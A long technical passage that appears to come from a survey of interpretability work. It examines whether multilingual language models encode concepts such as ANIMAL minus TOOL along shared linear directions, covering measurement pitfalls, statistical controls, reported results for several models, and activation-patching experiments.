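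The probe can also learn features that only correlate with the concept. For example, Park and colleagues note that if French text is disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to respond partly to French. A direction estimated from clean word pairs avoids this problem. It can still serve as a probe, because Park and colleagues prove that when the next word must be either *king* or *queen*, the log-odds of *queen* are proportional to the dot product of g with the final hidden state. Researchers comparing languages should at least use the same estimator for each one, because a French probe and an English difference of means might disagree even if the model represents the concept identically in both languages.

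### Angles and the causal inner product

Every cosine depends on an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The ordinary dot product is one such rule. More generally, ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that makes every non-zero vector's length positive. For unembedding vectors, Park and colleagues propose the causal inner product:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

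Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which these vectors vary a lot.

Suppose the English direction is (2, 1) and the French direction is (2, −1). With the ordinary dot product, their cosine is 0.6. If the vocabulary has a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1/1 = 0, so they are perpendicular under that inner product. If the variances are swapped, their cosine under the causal inner product is about 0.88.

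Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary freely to be perpendicular. They assume that the values of two such concepts are independent for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For instance, knowing that a word is French barely helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. They prove that the right inner product then belongs to a family built from the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, with one free number for each dimension. They choose the simplest member, although nothing in the theory requires that choice. It removes the ambiguity about coordinates. If an invertible matrix A transforms all the unembedding vectors, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, its inverse cancels the transformation, and every cosine stays the same.

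The ordinary dot product works better than this theory predicts. In Llama 2, Park and colleagues found that it made most concepts that can vary independently nearly perpendicular too. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. However, word frequency had high ordinary cosines with many concepts that should be independent of it, and the causal inner product reduced them. In Google's Gemma 2B, ordinary cosines didn't reflect meaning, but causal ones still did.

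A researcher could also object that a trained model has one actual set of vectors, so the ordinary angles between them are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that the angles describe only that model until somebody shows that they stay the same across training runs.

Critics question whether we can learn much about a model from perpendicular concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. For a similar reason, Marinov and colleagues focus on the pairs of language contrasts that were not perpendicular, which matched known relationships between the languages. The criticism matters less for a test of shared directions, which looks for high cosines, but it is another reason to compare each cosine with a baseline.

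The causal inner product is also hard to apply to the middle layers because its justification involves unembedding vectors, which describe the model's output. A researcher could compute a covariance from hidden states instead, but inverting it in Llama 2 7B would require at least 4,097 words, far more than a typical concept set contains. It is simpler to report ordinary cosines and check whether the conclusion still holds after a reasonable rescaling.

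### Leave-one-out projection

A word pair's difference vector will point partly along an average that includes it, even when the concept has no direction. For example, ten perpendicular difference vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their average.

Leave-one-out projection removes this bias. For each pair i, the researcher estimates the direction from all the other pairs, written g₍₋ᵢ₎, and computes

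pᵢ = ⟨γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0)), g₍₋ᵢ₎⟩

Unrelated differences now give values around zero. Park and colleagues used this projection to test 27 concepts, with 100,000 random word pairs as the baseline. For categories, the researcher can leave out one animal and one tool at a time.

In a multilingual test, the researcher should leave out the words for a test concept in every language when estimating the direction. If *chien* helped to determine the direction, *dog* is not a fresh test word, because the model probably gives the two words similar vectors.

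### Separating concept from language

The sum behind the second account of the shared space, a shared direction plus a language offset, can be written for concept c in language ℓ as

h(c, ℓ) = m + u(c) + o(ℓ) + r(c, ℓ)

Here m is the grand mean. Mathewson estimates the concept part u(c) as the average of that concept's word vectors across all languages minus m, and the language offset o(ℓ) as the average of all word vectors in that language minus m. The residual r(c, ℓ) is what remains. Any complete table of vectors can be split this way, so learning about the model requires measuring how much each part contributes.

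For groups A (animals) and T (tools) in the same language, the difference of means is

d(ℓ) = [ū(A) − ū(T)] + [r̄(A, ℓ) − r̄(T, ℓ)]

where a bar denotes an average over the group. The grand mean and the offset cancel, as they did for *chien* and *marteau*. The first bracket is identical in every language, so only the residuals can make the French and English directions differ.

The offset cancels only if both groups of words come from one language, or from the same mixture of languages. Suppose a researcher pools French and English words, but some words are missing, so 8 of the 10 animal words are French and only 5 of the 10 tool words are. The estimated direction then contains 0.3 times the difference between the French and English offsets, which could be larger than the category difference. The equation also uses the same offset for every word in a language. If the French offset applied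 to animal words but not to tool words, part of it would end up in the residuals and change the French direction.

### Cosine, probe transfer and translation retrieval

The most direct comparison is the cosine between two languages' directions. It ignores length, so it can be 1 even if the gap between animals and tools is ten times smaller in one language. It also depends on how far apart the concepts are. For a single pair of concepts, Mathewson shows that the expected cosine between one language's difference and the average difference is about

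D / √(D² + σ²)

where D is the length of the average difference and σ² the variance that the residuals add. If σ is 1, concepts at a distance of 1 get a cosine of about 0.71 and those at a distance of 3 get 0.95. In Mathewson's data, the correlation between distance and agreement was 0.84. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from raw cosines alone that languages share ANIMAL minus TOOL more fully than BIRD minus FISH. Mathewson corrected for distance by comparing related concepts with unrelated ones that were equally far apart, and the related ones still agreed better.

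In probe transfer, the researcher fits a direction in one language and uses it to classify words in another. Xu and colleagues count how often the English vector gives the positive text in a French pair a higher score than the negative one. The language offset cancels because both texts are French. With a fixed cut-off, the offset can cause errors unless the researcher re-estimates the probe's constant b on French words.

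High transfer accuracy doesn't establish that the directions are the same. For example, French animals and tools might lie 5 units on either side of their midpoint, along a direction whose cosine with the English one is only 0.2. Along the English direction, they would still lie 1 unit on either side. If words in each category had a standard deviation of 0.3 along it, the English direction would classify nearly all of them correctly. An advantage of measuring transfer is that it can show whether transfer works better one way than the other between two languages, whereas a cosine is the same both ways. Xu and colleagues call transfer successful if the other language's vector does at least as well as the language's own. By this standard, they found that transfer between a language with much training text and one with little often worked only one way.

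Translation retrieval compares the positions of individual word vectors. For each French word, the researcher finds the nearest English vector and checks whether it belongs to the translation. The researcher should first subtract each language's mean, so that the language offset doesn't determine which vector is nearest. Even then, the result depends on the word list. A random guess is right one time in 12 with the animals and tools from the previous section, but one time in 4,397 with a large wordnet list. Close neighbours such as *axe* and *hatchet* also lower the score but have little effect on the category direction. Retrieval can also succeed for every word when the category directions differ, if the individual words have enough in common with their translations.

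### Narrow cones, centring and mismatched layers

Retrieval and other comparisons of single words are distorted most when hidden states lie in a narrow cone. If every word's vector is the sum of a shared part with a squared length of 3 and its own unrelated part with a squared length of 1, the cosine between any two words is about 3/4. Subtracting the grand mean removes the shared part, while subtracting each language's own mean also removes the offset between languages. For bare words, Mathewson found an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between translations of 0.574 after subtracting the grand mean and 0.411 after subtracting the language means. The means should come from the same concepts in every language, or differences between the word lists will look like differences between the languages.

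Centring does not change a difference of means within one language, because the vector subtracted from every word cancels. But if most of the variation between words lies along a few directions, the differences between unrelated groups of words also lie mostly along them, and two such differences can have a large positive or negative cosine by chance. Mathewson estimates that the concept parts are spread over the equivalent of about 39 dimensions, although the vectors have 1,024. Unrelated differences would then typically have cosines of about 1/√39, or 0.16, in either direction, instead of 1/√1,024, or 0.03.

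To counter this, researchers can remove the top principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. In Mathewson's data, removing one component reduced the average similarity of translations from 0.72 to 0.59, and removing ten reduced it to 0.56. The ranking of the concepts barely changed. The method is riskier for a set of animals and tools, because the difference between the categories may be the largest source of variation, and removing it would delete the direction the researchers want to measure. They should find the components in a broad vocabulary and check that none of them separates the categories.

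The directions should also come from the same layer. Hidden states in layers 10 and 20 have the same number of coordinates, but Yao and colleagues point out that the layers' directions still aren't comparable without an explicit map between them. They also warn that changing the coordinates of the query and key vectors in attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others, can change the cosines without changing the model's output.

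Comparing the same layer in both languages can mislead, since a model might build up the meaning of a Serbian word at a later layer than that of an English one. A researcher who suspects this can compare every layer in one language with every layer in the other. In Llama 2 7B, that gives 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best pair will look good partly by luck, so it is safer to choose the pair with one set of concepts and test it with another.

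### How repeated items create agreement

A translated concept set uses the same concepts in every language, so the directions estimated from it are similar across languages even when the categories are meaningless.

In an example with invented numbers, removing the grand mean and the language offset leaves each word with the vector u(c) + r(c, ℓ). The concept parts u(c) are independent of one another and have an expected squared length of 1. The residuals r(c, ℓ) are independent between languages and have an expected squared length of 0.25. A researcher randomly divides 20 concepts into two groups of ten, uses the same division in English and French, and computes the difference between the group means in each language.

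The expected dot product of the two directions comes from the concept parts, which the languages share. Averaging over ten concepts divides the variance of these parts by ten, and subtracting one average from another adds the two variances, so the expected dot product is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. Each direction's expected squared length also includes the residuals, which gives 1.25/10 + 1.25/10 = 0.25. The expected cosine is therefore about 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, even without a category effect.

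Using a longer list of concepts doesn't lower the cosine. With a hundred concepts in each group, the dot product and the squared length both shrink by a factor of ten, so the cosine is still 0.8. The model does encode *dog* and *chien* similarly, but this similarity between individual concepts produces a high cosine even when the groups are random.

If the researcher uses different concepts in each language, the expected dot product is zero. If both languages also share a true category difference with a squared length of 0.5, the cosine is about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 with different concepts and (0.5 + 0.2)/0.75 = 0.93 with the same concepts. The table also includes the case where each language has a category difference of that size but the two differences are perpendicular.

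| Invented case | Same concepts in both languages | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No category difference | 0.80 | 0 |
| One shared category difference | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Perpendicular category differences | 0.27 | 0 |

With repeated concepts, meaningless groups produce a cosine of 0.8, and a real shared direction raises it only to 0.93. This also affects published comparisons. Xu and colleagues translated all their datasets from English with Google Translate, so the cosines between their concept vectors also reflect the individual texts.

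Probe transfer has the same problem if the researcher tests the English direction on translations of the words used to estimate it. In the illustration, if the vectors are spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, a direction estimated from two random groups puts nearly every French word on the same side as its English equivalent, but it does no better than chance on new concepts. Testing on new items, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

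### Controls for a translated set

Random splits show how much agreement to expect without the category. The researcher repeatedly divides the concepts into two groups, using the same division in every language, and compares the resulting cosines with the cosine for the real categories. Each group should contain equal numbers of animals and tools so that the category difference cancels. Ten animals and ten tools allow 31,752 such splits, but the six of each in the previous section allow only 200. In the illustration, the cosines would average about 0.8 for the random splits, compared with 0.93 for the real categories. It also helps to compare the dot products, which differ more clearly (0.2 for the random splits and 0.7 for the real categories).

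With disjoint items, no concept appears in both languages. The researcher estimates the English direction from one half of the concepts and the French direction from the other half, then averages the cosine over many ways of dividing them. This requires a longer list, because the expected cosine of 0.67 assumes ten animals and ten tools in each language with no overlap, or 20 of each in total. With only ten of each, and so five per language, the expected cosine falls to 0.5. The two halves should not contain near-equivalents, such as *wolf* in English and *chien* in French, because these would bring back some of the shared concept part. Disjoint items also don't correct for a difference in word frequency between the categories.

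Shuffling the translations provides a weaker test. If the researcher assigns the French words to concepts at random, *chien* might count as a tool, and agreement between the languages should average about zero. The meaningless groups in the illustration would still pass easily, with a cosine of 0.8 compared with about 0 after shuffling, so passing shows only that translated words have something in common. Shuffling within a category is even less useful for a difference of means, because swapping *chien* and *cheval* leaves the average of the French animal words unchanged. It is useful for retrieval, where it shows whether the model distinguishes individual animals or only separates animals from other categories.

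Finally, the researcher needs to know how high the cosine could be. They can split the English concepts into two disjoint halves, estimate a direction from each, and use the cosine between them as the reliability of the English direction. If English and French share the direction exactly, the expected cosine between them with disjoint items is about

√(reliability in English × reliability in French)

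provided that all the estimates use groups of the same size. In the illustration, both reliabilities are 0.67, so the cosine of 0.67 between the languages is as high as it can be and gives no sign of a difference between them. If the observed cosine were 0.33, dividing by the ceiling would give about 0.5, which suggests that the directions really differ. This correction becomes unstable when the reliabilities are low, and chance can push the result above 1.

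The ceiling matters most for languages with little training text. If a language's reliability is 0.2 and that of English is 0.67, the cosine between their estimated directions can't be expected to exceed about 0.37, even if the true directions are identical. Xu and colleagues report that concept vectors are inconsistent between languages with much training text and those with little. Noisier estimates in languages with little text could explain part of that inconsistency.

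## What similarity measurements show about concepts and language identity

Most published measurements compare single words or whole languages rather than category directions such as ANIMAL minus TOOL. They are still relevant, because the direction from tools to animals can differ between languages only to the extent that individual words still differ after the language offset is removed.

### How close translations lie

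The measurements with the most languages come from Mathewson, who studied NLLB-200, a model that Meta trained to translate directly between 200 languages. Its encoder turns the source text into vectors, and a decoder writes the translation from them. Mathewson used a compact version with 600 million parameters and took the vectors from the last of the encoder's 12 layers, averaging over each word's tokens. Mathewson entered each of the 101 Swadesh concepts twice, as a bare word and inside the English carrier sentence. Both inputs included a tag naming the word's language, so some of the language offset may come from the tag rather than the word. This could not happen in a text generator that receives no tag.

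For bare words, concept accounts for 44.7% of the variance and language for 25.7%, far above the roughly 0.7% and 1% that random vectors in a table of this size would give. The English sentence reduced the language share but left the residual at about 30%, so the shared context made the languages' averages more alike without making individual words fit the additive formula any better.

Mathewson also computed a separation ratio, which is the average cosine distance between different concepts divided by the average cosine distance between translations of the same concept. For the distances between different concepts, each concept's vector is its average over all languages. When Mathewson shuffled the concept labels within each language, the ratio was 1.01. With the real labels, the ratio for bare words was only slightly higher, at 1.15, but it rose to 2.46 after Mathewson subtracted each language's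 mean vector. For words in the English sentence, the same subtraction raised the ratio from 2.25 to 2.69.

The language offset accounts for only part of the ratio's rise from 1.15 to 2.46, because subtracting the grand mean alone raised it to 1.76.

The ratio of 2.46 is also less impressive than it sounds. After centring, the concepts' average vectors point in all directions, so the average distance between them is close to 1 whatever the model has learned. For 101 vectors of equal length that sum to zero, it is exactly 1.01. The ratio is therefore roughly 1.01 divided by the distance between translations, which was 0.411. That distance means translations of a bare word had an average cosine of about 0.59 after centring, compared with about 0.62 in the English sentence. This is a good deal of shared meaning, but it leaves room for differences between languages. Shared spelling does not explain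 the similarity, because the ratio was slightly higher, at 2.60, when Mathewson compared only languages with different scripts.

Similarity across languages varies widely between concepts. Mathewson scored each concept by the average cosine among its translations in the English sentence, after removing the three largest principal components. Scores ranged from 0.12 for *louse* to 0.91 for *night*. Words for people averaged 0.77 and words for natural phenomena 0.72, while pronouns and words such as *this* averaged only 0.45. Low scores for pronouns make sense, since some languages have separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that doesn't. Animals averaged 0.60 but varied more than any other group, with *dog*, *fish* and *bird* far above *louse*. An ANIMAL direction estimated from common animals might therefore agree across languages much better than a direction that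 includes rarer animals.

These results come from a single preprint on one version of one model. NLLB-200's training also encourages similar representations for translations, because one decoder has to produce the same French sentence whether the source is Thai or Dutch. High agreement in such a model is weak evidence about models trained only to continue text.

### Agreement from layer to layer

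Mathewson repeated the measurements at every layer for a balanced selection of 39 languages, using the English sentence. The distances in the preprint supply a baseline for the raw cosines, since they also give the cosine between the average vectors of different concepts (the layers are numbered from 0 to 11):

| Layer | Translations of one concept | Averages of different concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
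| 6 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Translations had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 at layer 0. Their similarity peaked at layer 10 and fell slightly in the last layer. Similarity between different concepts fell even more there, so the model separated meanings most clearly in the last layer. The drop in similarity between translations therefore doesn't by itself show that the last layer is less language-neutral.

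The drift also varied by part of speech. Between the last two layers, similarity across languages fell by 0.15 for pronouns and 0.09 for verbs, whereas nouns such as *tree* and *dog* were most similar in the last layer. Mathewson suggests that the encoder is preparing grammatical details, such as person and number, for the decoder, but no experiment in the preprint tests this. The carrier sentence has a slot for a noun, so pronouns and verbs were ungrammatical in it, which may also have contributed to their drop in similarity.

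The choice of languages matters at least as much as the layer. In the last layer, the separation ratio after centring was 4.01 for the 39 languages but 2.69 for all 135, with the same words and sentence. Languages with less training text probably account for much of the difference. Mathewson found that the 40 languages with the most resources had an average distance of 0.24 from the other languages, compared with 0.30 for the remaining 95. Separation ratios from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the languages match.

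### Finding translations before and after a rotation

*Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) provides older evidence from text generators, including Llama 2. Its scores are the share of 1,397 test nouns for which translation retrieval finds the right English word. The retrieval corrects for vectors that are close to nearly all others.

The paper obtains the vectors in two ways. For Llama 2, the first uses the hidden state of a bare word's last token. The second uses the hidden state at the end of an English prompt that asks the model to summarize the concept in one word of the given language. Like Mathewson's carrier sentence, this prompt adds the same English context to every word.

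The paper then looks for a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that carries the other language's vectors onto the English ones. This method, called Procrustes analysis, finds the matrix W that minimizes the total squared distance between Wx and y over pairs of translations x and y, subject to W leaving all lengths and angles unchanged. A second score comes from fitting the rotation to 3,000 training concepts and searching again with the test nouns. For a third score, which the paper calls the ceiling, the test nouns themselves help to determine the rotation. These are the results for Llama 2 13B, in per cent:

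| Language | Bare word: no rotation | Rotation from training words | Ceiling | Prompt: no rotation | Rotation from training words | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.8 | 32.0 | 98.5 | 59.3 | 53.6 | 87.5 |
| Romanian | 21.1 | 14.6 | 96.1 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 82.4 |
| Basque | 13.7 | 5.7 | 97.0 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 75.3 |
| Finnish | 9.5 | 3.9 | 93.7 | 23.9 | 18.7 | 80.0 |
| Japanese | 24.2 | 6.4 | 98.1 | 15.6 | 23.5 | 88.1 |
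| Thai | 0.9 | 0.4 | 90.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 46.4 |

The scores without a rotation are the most relevant to shared positions, but spelling inflates some of them. About 15% of the French words in the set, 10% of the Romanian words and 4% of the Finnish words are spelled exactly like their English equivalents. When the input is only the word itself, Llama 2 produces identical vectors for identical spellings, so the search succeeds automatically. Such matches could account for roughly half of the French score of 30.8%. Japanese has no such words and still reached 24.2%, so identical spelling can't be the only reason the search works.

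The ceiling, which uses a rotation fitted to the test pairs themselves, is the least informative column. For bare Thai words the ceiling is 90.2%, but the score is 0.4% when the rotation is fitted to other words, so almost nothing in the fit carries over to new Thai words. Llama 2 13B has 5,120-dimensional hidden states, and the whole set has only 4,397 concepts, so even a rotation has a great deal of freedom to fit the pairs. The paper concludes from the ceiling that all the languages' concept spaces are almost equally alignable, but it doesn't include a ceiling for shuffled translations, which is needed to show how much that freedom contributes.

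With the training words alone, the rotation lowered the score in nine of the twelve comparisons. This may be because there were too few training words, so it isn't good evidence that the languages already share their coordinates. 3,000 words can't determine a rotation in all 5,120 dimensions, and the fit was still improving as words were added. For bare French words, the score was 15.4% with 1,000 training concepts, 24.8% with 2,000 and 32.0% with 3,000. The rotation also helped on a looser measure. With bare French words, the right translation was among the ten nearest vectors 51.9% of the time after the rotation, up from 43.4% before it. The rotation seems to have brought words closer to the right general area while disturbing exact matches.

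The score after rotation could be perfect even if the concept directions in the two languages were perpendicular. The paper doesn't estimate category directions before fitting the rotation, so its results can't distinguish a shared direction from separate directions that the rotation aligns.

The results also depend heavily on the model's training. With Aya 101, which Cohere built for 101 languages, 38.0% of Thai concepts matched the right English word without any rotation, compared with 0.9% for Llama 2 13B. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Aya 101 has an encoder and the paper averages its vectors over all of a word's tokens. Still, the near-absence of Thai from Llama 2's shared space looks like a result of how little Thai was in its training data.

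### Language identity as a set of directions

Mathewson found that the language offsets in NLLB-200 occupy the equivalent of about 13 dimensions for bare words, compared with 39 for the concept parts. The model therefore distinguishes 135 languages using far fewer than 135 independent directions, which suggests that related languages have similar offsets.

A comparison with how the languages sound supports this. Mathewson averaged the distance between translations over all concepts to get one distance for each pair of languages, then compared it with how differently the two languages pronounce basic words. Within subfamilies such as Romance and Slavic, the rank correlation was 0.65 across 321 pairs. It was still 0.57 for the 53 pairs with different scripts, such as Russian and Polish. For unrelated languages it fell to 0.04, largely because nearly all such pairs sound about as different as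 the measure allows. These distances combine the language offsets with the residuals of individual words, so we can't tell from them which of the two depends on how closely the languages are related.

Marinov and colleagues studied language identity more directly, in the text generators Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They chose four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they estimated a language direction from the unembedding vectors of translated words, such as *king* and *roi*, then measured the angles between these directions with the causal inner product.

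Most pairs of directions that had no language in common were close to perpendicular. This pattern would arise if the eight languages were points at equal distances from one another. The step from English to French would then be perpendicular to the step from German to Spanish, while two steps out of English would have a cosine of 0.5. When the word lists match, only seven of the 28 contrasts are independent, because the others can be calculated by adding or subtracting those seven. For example, the step from English to French plus the step from French to German must equal the step from English to German.

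Closely related languages depart from this pattern, because their directions are more similar to one another. Spelling may explain part of this similarity, since the directions involving German also overlapped with directions for capital letters, and German capitalizes all its nouns.

They also report that each family's four languages form a tetrahedron-like shape that is nearly perpendicular to the direction for the family as a whole. The shape itself shows little, because any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. The perpendicularity agrees with the theory of hierarchical concepts by Park and colleagues, but it needs to be compared with results for random groupings of languages, such as English, French, Dutch and Italian against the other four.

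In a further experiment, Marinov and colleagues added a language direction to the model's final hidden state and measured the effect on word probabilities. The odds shifted towards the target language, and more so the more of the direction they added, but they had little control over the text that the model went on to write. The shift in odds adds less evidence than it might seem to. The log-odds of *roi* against *king* are λ(x)·(γ(*roi*) − γ(*king*)). Adding α times a vector v to λ(x) must change them by

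α v·(γ(*roi*) − γ(*king*))

which always grows in a straight line with α. In the framework that Marinov and colleagues use, v is the language direction multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix. The product is then the causal inner product between the language direction and the step from *king* to *roi*. They had already measured that quantity when they tested how well word pairs fit the direction, so the two results are nearly the same measurement. The weak effect on writing is the new information.

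Marinov and colleagues tested language directions, not shared concept directions. They included a male-to-female direction for comparison but didn't estimate it separately in each language. They used leave-one-out projection with random word pairs as the baseline, which is the right control for their question. They didn't report split-half reliability, so the weaker signal for Dutch and Swedish could mean that the languages are close together or that there were too few good word pairs.

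### Which concepts a model places near each other

Languages could also share the pattern of similarities among concepts. Mathewson used colexification, where one word expresses two concepts, to test whether this pattern follows links between concepts that are common across languages. Within each language, pairs of concepts that share a word in at least three language families had an average cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for pairs that never share one. The average was 0.44 for pairs that share a word in at least five families. It was 0.30, almost the same as for pairs that never share a word, when the pair shares one in only one family, which is often a coincidence of sound.

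The averages of 0.37 and 0.29 were the same in languages that use separate words for the two concepts. Mathewson concludes that the model has learned how likely languages are to use one word for two concepts, and that this shows even when it processes a language with separate words for them. Translation training could teach it this. If *tree* and *wood* both translate to *drvo* in Serbian, training can push the encoder to give them similar vectors in English.

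A simpler explanation is that languages tend to colexify related concepts, and any good model gives related concepts similar vectors. A model trained only on English might show the same effect. Mathewson's closest control compares concepts within one semantic category, where the rank correlation between colexification and similarity was 0.32, compared with 0.13 across all 5,050 pairs. But concepts within a category still vary in how related they are, so a better test would match colexified pairs with other pairs that people judge equally close in meaning.

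The same problem affects a result about colours. According to a theory by the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay, languages typically acquire basic colour words in a certain order, with black and white first, then red, and purple, pink and orange among the last. Mathewson averaged the vectors for each of 11 colour words over 135 languages and found the direction along which the averages varied most. The colours' positions along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Berlin and Kay order (0.91 for bare words), excluding grey, which has no fixed place in the order.

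However, words for black, white and red are more common than words for purple and pink. If NLLB-200 encodes word frequency along a direction that its languages share, the colours would line up in roughly the same order even if the model encodes nothing about how languages develop. After Mathewson controlled for word length, which is related to frequency, the linear correlation across all 11 colours was 0.70. Controlling for frequency directly would test this explanation better.

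### Steps between concepts

Mathewson's analysis of difference vectors comes closest to testing shared concept directions. It covers 15 related pairs, such as *man* and *woman* or *fire* and *water*, and seven unrelated pairs, such as *tree* and *red* or *stone* and *sleep*. For each pair, Mathewson subtracted one word's vector from the other's in every language, then measured the cosine between each language's difference and the average difference. The cosine averaged 0.84 over all 22 pairs, which looks like strong evidence for shared directions.

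But the unrelated pairs scored higher than the related ones (0.86 against 0.82). An unrelated pair like *tree* and *red* scores well because the two words are far apart, which raises the expected agreement whatever their relation. This is the repeated-item effect from the previous section, with one word on each side instead of ten.

Mathewson corrected for distance in several ways. One was to fit a straight line predicting a pair's agreement from the distance between its concepts, then compare each pair with the line. On average, related pairs lay 0.012 above the line and unrelated pairs 0.025 below it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and leaving the tested language out of the average difference gave almost the same result. Another way was to compare related pairs with equally distant unrelated pairs. The related pairs scored 0.82 against 0.78, but the evidence for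 this difference was weaker (p = 0.045).

Mathewson's clearest result came from measuring, for each language, the cosine between the residuals of the two words in a pair. The cosine averaged 0.17 for related pairs and zero for unrelated ones, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. *Man* and *woman* scored highest, at 0.35. So if a language's vector for *man* deviates from the usual pattern, its vector for *woman* tends to deviate in a similar way.

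This link between residuals can account for most of what remained after the distance correction. A deviation that both words share cancels when one is subtracted from the other, just as the language offset does. If the two residuals are equally large and have a cosine of 0.17, the variance they add to the difference falls by 17%. By the formula for expected agreement in the previous section, this reduction alone would raise a cosine of 0.78 to about 0.81, close to the observed 0.82. The result is real, but it may have less to do with the relation between *man* and *woman* than with differences in how languages treat words for people.

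The same finding is a reason for caution about directions such as ANIMAL minus TOOL. If French shifts all its animal words one way and its tool words another, the subtraction doesn't cancel those shifts. Adding more animals and tools doesn't reduce them either, because each new word has the same shift as the rest of its category. The French and English directions would then really differ, by an amount that can't be predicted from the agreement for *man* and *woman*. Mathewson didn't estimate directions for whole categories, so the size of such shifts is unknown.

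The preprint's controls address distance, shuffled labels and the influence of the tested language. They do not include random groupings of concepts, or directions estimated from different concepts in different languages. They also lack a measure of reliability, which would help explain why difference vectors agreed with the average better in high-resource languages (0.89) than in low-resource ones (0.80). Low-resource languages might have somewhat different concept directions, or the same directions but noisier vectors. Placing each word in several sentences and comparing the resulting difference vectors within each language would help distinguish these explanations.

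### Directions for fairness and harmfulness

Xu and colleagues (2024) estimated one direction for each concept in each language and compared the results, although their concepts are about values rather than things. They tested models from the Llama 2, Qwen and BLOOMZ families in 16 languages, ranging from English and Chinese to Swahili and Chichewa. Llama 2 learned mostly from English, Qwen from Chinese and English, and BLOOMZ from a more even mixture.

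The first test was whether each language's own direction could distinguish positive from negative text in new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. For every language in a model's training data, accuracy averaged over the seven concepts was at least 65%. The lowest average was for the smallest model, the 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ, in Chichewa, which makes up only 0.00007% of its training data. The 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ exceeded 81% in 10 of its 12 languages. These figures slightly overstate accuracy because they are for the best layer in each case. Accuracy and the similarity of directions across languages were both highest in the middle layers.

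The pattern of cosines between languages differed from model to model. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the non-English directions resembled one another more than they resembled the English ones. Machine translation may be part of the reason, since only the English texts were originals, but it can't be the whole reason, because the same texts produced a different pattern in BLOOMZ. In that model, the English directions were similar to those of the other widely represented languages, and the outliers were the four languages with the least training text: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa.

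Noisy estimates alone can't explain these four outliers. Tamil and Telugu, which belong to the same family, had very similar directions, and so did Swahili and Chichewa. Independent noise in each language would have lowered those cosines too. The directions in these languages therefore contain something consistent that is missing from the directions in better-represented languages. It could be a different concept of fairness or harmfulness. But because every direction was computed from translations of the same texts, the model might instead have misinterpreted the same sentences in similar ways in both Tamil and Telugu.

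Language family correlated more strongly with the cosines once Xu and colleagues took the amount of training text into account. Over all pairs of languages in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation between the cosines and the languages' family relationship was −0.04. When they grouped the languages by amount of training text and averaged the groups' correlations, it was 0.77. For grammatical similarity, the correlation rose from −0.12 to 0.63. In BLOOMZ, the grouped correlations were lower, at 0.36 for family relationship and 0.52 for grammatical similarity. A model with 12 languages has only 66 pairs, and each group has fewer, so the exact values are uncertain.

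Testing on new texts protects the accuracy figures from the repeated-item effect, but it doesn't protect the cosines. Xu and colleagues report a separate check that cosines between their vectors reflect genuine correlation. Using different texts for each language would still be a useful control, and comparing directions estimated from two halves of one language's texts would show how reliable the estimates are. Both are feasible with these datasets, since Xu and colleagues found that a small number of texts is enough to estimate a direction.

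The transfer results show that directions can differ between languages and still separate the same texts. In Llama 2, English had the most distinctive directions, yet directions transferred mainly from English and other well-represented languages to languages with less training text.

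## Moving concepts between languages by patching and steering

A concept can have similar vectors in two languages without the model using what they share, because later layers may not use much of what a hidden state encodes. The vectors for *chien* and *dog* could have a high cosine similarity partly because both words are short, common nouns, while the model translates them using the parts of the vectors that differ. Linear probes have the same weakness, since they show only that a researcher can read a concept from the hidden states.

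Researchers can test what a model uses by changing a hidden state and observing the output. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run, while steering adds a direction to the hidden states. If a vector from German text makes the model write the correct Chinese word, the later layers can evidently use that vector to write Chinese. The model may still work differently without the intervention.

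### BOOK in place of LEMON

Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts. In their example, the source prompt lists five German words with their Italian translations, followed by *Buch* ("book") and an opening quotation mark. The model should then write *libro*. The target prompt has the same format but uses French and Chinese. The word to translate is *citron* ("lemon"), and the correct answer is 柠檬.

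In the first experiment, they took the hidden state of the final quotation mark in the source prompt and put it in place of the one in the target prompt, at a single layer. The model then completed the target prompt, and its answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer | Concept and language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 | LEMON in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | *limone* | LEMON in Italian |
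| About 16 to 31 | *libro* | BOOK in Italian |

After the patch, the remaining layers can still use the rest of the target prompt. Up to layer 11, the transplanted state contains neither the output language nor the concept, so the model gets both from the target prompt. From about layer 12, the state contains the output language, Italian, but the model still gets the concept from *citron*. From about layer 16, the state contains both Italian and the concept BOOK.

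A control supports this account of the early layers. When the source prompt had the same layout but random words in random languages, patching up to layer 11 didn't lower the probability of the correct Chinese answer. The quotation mark's state at those layers seems to encode only that an answer goes there. The middle stage was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models compute the language and the concept at closer to the same time.

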